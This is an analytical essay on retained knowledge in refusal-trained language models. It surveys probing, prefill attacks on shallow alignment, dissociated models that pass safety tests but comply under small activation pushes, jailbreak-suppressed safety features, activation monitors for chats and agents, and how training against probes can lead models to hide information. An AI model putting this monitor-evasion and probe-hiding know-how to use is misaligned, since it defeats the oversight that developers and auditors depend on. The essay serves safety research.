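A probe with a correlation of 0.8 would yield at most about 164 bits about one attribute of all 222 countries and territories in Shrivastava and Holtzman's study. That is roughly the information in a 160-character text message, and it includes the countries whose answers the attacker needed to train the probe.

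The calculation is only a guide, because real attributes are rarely Gaussian and a prediction can carry more information than its correlation shows if the relationship is curved. Bits also don't measure harm. A probe is most useful to people who already know nearly everything else. For example, a baker who has the whole recipe except the oven temperature needs just one number, and even a rough estimate might be enough to start experimenting.

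A probe can also be nearly worthless to an attacker who already has related information. Under the same Gaussian assumption, the information the probe adds to what the attacker knows depends on the partial correlation. In the earlier life-expectancy example, the partial correlation controlling for wealth is only 0.15, so an attacker who can look up each country's wealth would gain about 0.02 bits per country from the probe instead of 0.74.

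### When the decoder writes sentences

Generative probes seem to avoid both limits. They can answer questions about an attribute they had no labels for in training, and they answer in words. The activations also have enough room for the two-page procedure, since a vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 65,000 bits, ten times as much as the procedure.

Some of that room holds text from the model's input. Li and colleagues trained a language model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a model's input from its activations. It did so with high fidelity when given the activations at every token position in one layer. On most tasks in a common test of generative probes, a language model given only these reconstructions did about as well as a probe that read the activations directly. This is disappointing for anyone hoping to read stored knowledge. It would be more useful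 to someone who had obtained recordings of activations from other people's conversations, since these might reveal what those people wrote.

The decoder's own knowledge then has to be ruled out as the source of an answer, because a decoder that has worked out the input can use that knowledge to respond. Li and colleagues show how convincing such answers can look in another test with invented people, whose attributes fitted their names, so that a name was a clue to country of origin. One generative probe named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes between people and trained another model on the result, accuracy on country fell to 3%. Overall, the decoders' answers matched the original attributes better than those the second model had learned, which suggests that the answers were based on the names.

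A retrained model can invent answers, but a generative probe adds a second language model, the decoder, which may also invent them. An auditor can catch the decoder doing this by using planted facts and a text-only control. An attacker looking for an unknown fact could run the same control, but still couldn't tell whether the decoder's answer was right without checking it elsewhere.

An attacker also cannot take a decoder made for one model and expect it to work well on another. Li and colleagues trained a version of Ministral to read Llama 3's activations, and it answered between 0% and 20% of questions correctly, depending on the task. A decoder based on Llama 3 answered 41% to 84% correctly. Training a decoder for a particular model requires access to that model and considerable computing power, and someone with both could also retrain the model to answer.

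## What does retained knowledge imply for alignment?

Developers who train a model to refuse may want two things. One is containment, which means that people can't get certain knowledge out of the model. The other is a good disposition, which means that the model reliably acts well, even in situations nobody tested. A locked filing cabinet contains its records without having any disposition, and a doctor can be discreet even though nothing physically stops her from repeating what patients tell her. Probing, retraining and activation editing show how people with access to a model can get around its refusals, so they bear directly on containment, but their implications for disposition are less obvious.

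### Three readings of the same evidence

One reading is that alignment is shallow, meaning that training has taught the model to refuse but has otherwise hardly changed it. The best argument for this is that a real change in disposition should survive a small change in circumstances, and refusals often don't. A person who objects to a task, for example, would usually still object after finding the first paragraph already written. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) call current alignment "strong but shallow". They tested models that had to continue a harmful reply someone else had begun. A beginning of only 25 tokens cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10% in several models. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing for longer, but after 100 tokens it refused less than 25% of the time.

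This is good evidence about the model's disposition but little evidence about retained knowledge. A model that had never learned any chemistry might also continue a reply about chemistry and get the chemistry wrong.

Another reading is that a well-aligned model is like a trustworthy expert who knows dangerous things and declines to share them. On this view, retaining dangerous knowledge is not a failure, and a good assistant may need it. For example, an assistant can't warn someone about mixing two cleaning products unless it knows what they produce. OpenAI acts on something like this view when it keeps advanced cyber skills in GPT-6 Astra and makes them available to selected testers. The weakness of this argument is that the model's good disposition is only assumed. Finding a dangerous fact with a probe is not evidence for or against that disposition.

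According to the third reading, we can't tell from a model's outputs whether it is a trustworthy expert or only shallowly trained, so we need evidence from inside it. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) defend this view in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, arguing that a refusal on the tested prompts doesn't show whether the model was robustly safe or "one small step from complying". OpenAI reached a related conclusion about Astra, deciding that it needs ways to audit alignment beyond reading the model's written reasoning.

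### Do refused associations affect other decisions?

The case for shallow alignment would be much stronger if the things a model refuses to say affected its decisions on other questions. Shrivastava and Holtzman's pairwise judgements don't show this, because each one is the refused question in another form. They also imagine a user who mentions an occupation and asks what to study next. That case would be a proper test, and it could go as follows.

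An experimenter would first ask the model for study advice for people in many occupations, leaving its refusals intact, and have raters who can't see the occupation score how demanding the suggested subjects are. The experimenter would then shift the activations for each occupation up and down by several amounts along the direction that a probe uses to read average IQ. If the association drives the advice, the suggested subjects should become more or less demanding in step with the shift. Shifts of the same size in random directions should have much less effect, and so should shifts along the direction for a related attribute, such as income, once the experimenter has removed its overlap with IQ.

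Finally, the experimenter would remove the IQ component and check whether the differences between occupations shrink. A model might respond to an artificial shift along a direction it hardly uses in ordinary conversation, and the experimenter could detect this only by removing the component.

The first step needs no access to activations. If an association affects a model's advice, anyone can look for the effect by changing "electrician" to "architect" in an otherwise identical request and comparing the replies. Developers who found such an effect could train the model on the advice itself. A positive result would therefore show that training had covered the direct question but missed the indirect ones. That is a serious gap, but output-level training might be able to close it. The interventions would help developers find the cause and predict which other replies to check.

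### Two models with the same refusals

Suppose two models each refuse whenever some internal number is above 0. On harmful requests, the number is 5 in the first model and 0.5 in the second. Both models refuse every time, so an ordinary safety test gives them the same score. But lowering the number by 1 makes the second model comply, while the first still refuses.

Jiang and colleagues built similar pairs from small chat models in the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each model, they trained an openly harmful version and averaged the difference between its activations and the original's on harmful requests to get a direction from safe to harmful. They then trained another copy to refuse harmful requests by default, but comply when they added a fixed vector along that direction at one middle layer. The vector was 6% as long as a typical activation.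 The training also kept the copy's ordinary replies close to the original's and pulled its activations toward those of the harmful version. They call the result a dissociated model because its behaviour doesn't match its internal state.

The table gives the result for the original model first and the dissociated one second.

| Test | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with direct harmful requests | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
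| Compliance when an optimiser chooses a small push to the activations | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Compliance after a push along the harmful direction | 0%, 96% | 8%, 83% | 17%, 88% |
| Compliance of the original model after receiving the tested model's activations | 0%, 17% | 2%, 55% | 13%, 43% |
| Harmful training steps needed to reach 80% compliance | 10, 5 | 16.7, 5 | 25, 5 |

On direct requests, the dissociated models look at least as safe as the originals, but the two respond differently to every intervention. Random perturbations of the same size as the optimised ones produced compliance at most 12% of the time. Training on 20 harmful examples, four per step, was enough to break the dissociated models, while the originals took between 40 and 100. The gap remained when the examples came from a data set that was not used to build the models.

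Jiang and colleagues also propose a Latent Vulnerability Score, which measures how much safety a model loses for a push of a given size. If $S$ is a rating of how harmless a reply is, $y$ and $y'$ are the replies before and after the push, and $\delta$ is the push, then

$$\text{LVS} = \frac{\max\left(S(y) - S(y'),\, 0\right)}{\log(1 + \lVert\delta\rVert) + 0.0001}$$

A push of length 3 that lowers the rating by 2 points gives a score of about 1.44. The dissociated models scored 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as the originals at the layer where the researchers had trained the weakness. The length of a push depends on the scale of a model's activations, which differs between model families, so the score is best for comparing versions of one model.

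These pairs also count against the inference from retained knowledge to shallow alignment. Each dissociated model began as a copy of the original, so the two share nearly everything they learned in pretraining, yet one is far easier to push into harmful replies. Retained knowledge therefore can't measure how deep a model's alignment goes. The comparison is imperfect because the dissociated models also saw harmful replies during their construction and may have learned something from them.

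### Could an observer have noticed?

Jiang and colleagues conclude that an audit has to intervene on a model, because a fixed probe on its activations couldn't tell the dissociated models from the originals either. They had trained the probe on the original model's activations during its replies, to distinguish refusals from compliant replies. In every model, its average scores for the two kinds of reply differed by at least 0.988 out of 1. But a dissociated model does write refusals without intervention, and the probe correctly identifies them because it was trained to recognize refusals, not to detect how close a model is to complying.

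A different probe might have done better. Jiang and colleagues found that, just before the reply begins, the dissociated models' activations were close to the harmful version's through the middle layers, as they had been trained to be. An auditor would need a harmful version for comparison to see this, but could make one with access to the weights. The experiment shows that ordinary tests and one reasonable probe can miss a serious weakness, but it doesn't show that observation must fail.

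Outputs can also reveal more when the tester searches for weak points. An automated search for prompts that defeat refusals succeeded on 52% of requests with the dissociated Llama model, against 16% with the original. Runs that reached their target took a median of 21 steps with the dissociated model and 166 with the original. However, the search used the model's gradients, so a tester with only a chat window couldn't run it. Ordinary jailbreak prompts gave inconsistent results. The dissociated Llama was easier to break than its original, but the dissociated Gemma was harder.

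There is a mathematical limit to how far outputs and internal states can come apart. Lee and Kondor consider two models that give identical scores to every token on every input. If their final hidden states have the same number of dimensions, and no dimension is redundant, those states must be related by

$$h'(x) = M\,h(x)$$

where $M$ is a fixed invertible matrix. (If the final step also adds constants to the scores, $M\,h(x)$ may come with a constant shift.) Anything a linear probe can read from one model's final state, a suitably adjusted linear probe can read from the other's. So a difference between two models must show up in an earlier layer, or in the scores for some input. This is little comfort to an auditor, who can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and whose concern may well lie in the earlier layers.

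Nobody knows how common such models are. Jiang and colleagues built theirs on purpose. They ran the same tests on four aligned models that other developers had released, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and found no large weakness of this kind. The clearest sign of one was in a Qwen2.5 model, which complied with 16 of 60 requests after a push in the harmful direction and 8 of 60 after a push in a random direction.

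### Safety features that stay silent

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) gives another reason why a probe might miss something important. The paper uses transcoders, which approximate an MLP's computation using a large set of features that people can often interpret. About 99% of the features are inactive on any given prompt. A feature may be inactive because nothing in the prompt would activate it, or because other features are suppressing it. Its activation is zero in both cases, so a probe on feature activations can't distinguish them.

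The researchers looked for features that promote refusal and that jailbreaks suppress. In each of five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they picked 50 candidates that were more active on refused requests than on harmless ones, then switched them off one at a time. For between 78% and 100% of the candidates, this turned at least one refusal into compliance, which is a weak test. Switching off the most influential feature in each model produced compliance in 54% to 83% of trials, according to the summary table, though the text gives a higher top figure for one model. Two of the five are base models with no refusal training, so their refusals may already have been fragile.

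A second experiment kept the prompt the same and strengthened the features that suppress the safety feature, without changing the safety feature directly. Doubling their activation lowered the safety feature's activation by 24% on average and turned 9% of refusals into compliance. At eight times their usual activation, these figures rose to 42% and 29%. Raising random features from the same layers to eight times their usual activation gave only 6% and 5%. A model can therefore stop refusing because a safety feature has become less active, even if no harmful feature becomes more active.

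The score that they use to rank features is less convincing. It multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{CAP} = z_\alpha \times z_\gamma \times \text{SC}$$

Here $z_\alpha$ measures how strongly the model's state drives the feature, $z_\gamma$ measures how strongly other features suppress it, and SC is the share of refusals that fail when the feature is off. The score can be high even when $z_\alpha$ and $z_\gamma$ are both low, although Swain and Dutta say it is high only when all three terms are high. Both are measured relative to the average feature, so both can be negative, which makes their product positive. A feature with −1.5 for both gets the same score as one with 1.5 for both and the same SC. Also, $z_\alpha$ is calculated from a residual stream that already includes the effect of the suppressing features, so it doesn't measure what the drive would be without them.

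When Swain and Dutta restored a suppressed feature to its earlier level after a successful jailbreak, the model rarely went back to refusing. They conclude that refusal depends on several features together. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* similarly found that making a model answer took fewer changes than making it refuse again. Finding one intact safety feature is therefore poor evidence to an auditor that a model will refuse.

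### The same readings as a defence

Retained knowledge can also help to enforce a refusal. A model that has learned what makes a request dangerous may still represent the danger in its activations when a jailbreak gets it to comply, and a detector that reads those activations can stop the reply.

OpenAI and Anthropic already include such detectors in their safeguards. Academic work on open models has produced more detailed results, but these depend heavily on which test is used.

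*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) reports that rewording harmful requests, for instance as role-play, cut models' refusals by 41% but lowered the performance of probes on the middle layers by only 6%. The models were therefore still distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones in many of the cases where they went on to answer. The paper's detector, Sentinel, combines activations from several layers. Its average accuracy over four test sets was between 90% and 94% for six models.

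The false alarms are much worse than this suggests. On a test set of tweets and other labelled texts, Sentinel's accuracy was about 84%. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that about 84% of those texts were harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have been about as accurate. They also imply that Sentinel nearly did this, flagging 91% to 100% of the harmless texts, depending on the model. When its threshold was set to flag only 1% of harmless texts, it caught 5% to 26% of the harmful ones.

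The training data may be the cause. Liu and colleagues trained the detector on 1,000 sexual or otherwise explicit prompts and 1,000 cheerful sentences about home life, and a classifier can tell these apart without learning much about harm in general.

*Any-Depth Alignment* reports far fewer false alarms. As the model writes a reply, Zhang and colleagues briefly insert the marker that opens the assistant's turn and read the activations there with a linear probe, which they trained on a large collection of real and adversarial conversations. When Gemma 2 had to continue a harmful reply that was already 500 tokens long, it refused at most 1.3% of the time on its own, while the probe stopped at least 99.7% of the replies. On eight sets of harmless questions, the probe wrongly stopped between 0% and 1.8% of replies. The check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the reply is, whereas a separate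 guard model takes nearly 500 milliseconds for a reply of 10,000 tokens.

The probe might be drawing on ordinary reading comprehension rather than what Zhang and colleagues interpret as the model's innate sense of harm. 500 tokens are usually enough to recognise a harmful reply, and IBM's Granite Guardian, which uses only the text, caught 96% to nearly 100% of the same replies. Running the probe on a base model, before any refusal training, would show how much of the signal comes from alignment. The probe's advantage over Granite Guardian was clearer on harmless questions containing alarming words, where the probe had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and Granite Guardian had one of 8.6%.

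When harmful requests are rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can be wrong about most of the requests it flags. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector catches all of these but also flags 0.2% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would flag 100 harmful ones and about 200 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its flags would be mistakes.

### Watching what agents do

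Language models increasingly act as agents that search files, send messages and make payments, and an action can be harmful even if every message looks innocent. For example, an agent asked to review an invoice should not pay it, even if the payment request is polite. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) examines whether guard models, which label conversations safe or unsafe, detect this kind of harmful action.

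Jiao and Anderson used 180 pairs of agent records with identical messages and actions. In one record of each pair, the description of the tool that the agent used lacked important details, such as which field takes a password. The labels from three guard models ranked the unsafe record higher no more often than chance, but a direction in the guards' activations ranked it correctly in up to 94% of pairs, and in up to 98% in general-purpose models. When they damaged the description of a tool that the agent never used, the readout was close to chance. This control rules out a direction that simply detects damaged descriptions.

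Their detector, TACIT, reads activations from an ordinary language model as it processes the whole record. The researchers scored it with macro-F1. For each class, safe and unsafe, F1 combines precision (how many of the flagged cases belong to the class) with recall (how many of the class's cases the detector finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

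TACIT's best version had a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over both classes) of 86.2 out of 100 across six benchmarks, against 62.3 for the best guard model. Its lead was much smaller on benchmarks missing from its training data, at 65.7 against 61.1. On one of these, TraceSafe, it scored 48.3, while random guessing would score about 50. Like Sentinel, it seems to learn a good deal about particular datasets. Jiao and Anderson report that its precision and recall are fairly balanced, but we can't tell from this how often it would interrupt an agent doing legitimate work.

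Attackers can often defeat a monitor of this kind by optimising their inputs against it. In a test by Sentinel's own developers, up to 58% of such attempts got past it. Monitors also don't stop someone who runs an open-weight model, because that person can delete them.

### What happens when training includes the probe?

If a model is trained until a probe stops detecting harmful processing, it may learn to keep the information where the probe can't read it. Zhang and colleagues suggest similar training when they propose their signal as a reward for reinforcement learning.

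Suppose a model stores a piece of information $s$ in the first of two numbers, so its activations are $(s, 0)$. The next layer uses the first number to write the reply. A probe with weights $(1, 0)$ also reads $s$, and developers add a training penalty equal to the square of the probe's output. Training can bring the penalty to zero by stopping the model from computing $s$, which changes its replies. It can also move $s$ to the second number, making the activations $(0, s)$, and have the next layer read that number instead, which leaves the replies the same. The old probe then outputs zero, but a new probe with weights $(0, 1)$ would recover $s$ perfectly.

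If the rest of the training rewards replies that depend on $s$, moving the information gives a lower total loss than losing it. This can happen without any intent to hide the information, because ordinary training favours whatever lowers the loss. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Bailey and colleagues in which models behave safely while evading the internal defences they were optimised against.

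Developers can make hiding harder by fitting new probes throughout training, as PARS does. In the example, a newly fitted probe would find $s$ in its new place. But the model could still store $s$ in a place or form that even new linear probes can't read.

If training fails to erase a dangerous fact, the developers are in roughly the same position as before, except that they may now believe the fact is gone. Failed erasure is worse when the probe is meant to detect a bad disposition, such as a tendency to deceive, because the training may leave the disposition in place but stop the probe from detecting it.

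A sensible precaution is to keep some probes out of training and use them only for checking. If results improve on the training probes but not on the reserved ones, the model has probably just learned to satisfy the training probes. The reserved probes also become less informative if developers keep discarding models until one passes, although this puts far less pressure on the model than training does. Choosing the best of 16 models is equivalent to at most four yes-or-no decisions, whereas a training run adjusts billions of parameters thousands of times.

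### When is training the outputs enough?

The answer depends on what could go wrong and who has access to what.

| Threat | Access | Is output-level training enough? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual requests for harmful content | Chat | Usually | Text filters for the most serious hazards |
| Repeated, skilled attempts | Chat | No | Monitors on text and activations, and limits on accounts |
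| Misuse of an open-weight or stolen model | Weights | No | Filtering the training data |
| Refused associations that bias other replies | Ordinary use | Yes, if the training covers those replies | Interventions that identify the cause |
| A model that behaves well mainly on tests | The model's own tools and permissions | No | Interventions, reserved probes and fewer permissions |

For someone who only types into a chat window, it makes no difference whether the knowledge is still in the model, as long as the refusals hold. They hold well against casual requests, but a persistent user is more likely to get past them. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyberattack jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests. If 20 attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 83% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but a high refusal rate per attempt clearly isn't enough, and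 providers also need monitoring.

Output-level training does little to contain knowledge once someone has the weights, because 100 or fewer harmful examples broke all three of the ordinary models Jiang and colleagues tested. Filtering the training data protects better, at least for facts the model can do without, but it's much less suited to skills like programming, which attackers and defenders both need.

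Removing knowledge mostly doesn't help when the worry is the model's own behaviour, because a model that knows no virology can still deceive its users or exceed its permissions. Output-level training can improve such behaviour, and for a model that only gives advice, broad testing of that advice may be enough. For an agent that can move money or change its own training code, failures in a few untested situations could do serious damage, and the dissociated models show that a model can pass tests and still have a large hidden weakness. Developers of such agents have good reason to test how easily a small internal change alters what the agents do, and to give independent evaluators enough access to repeat the test.
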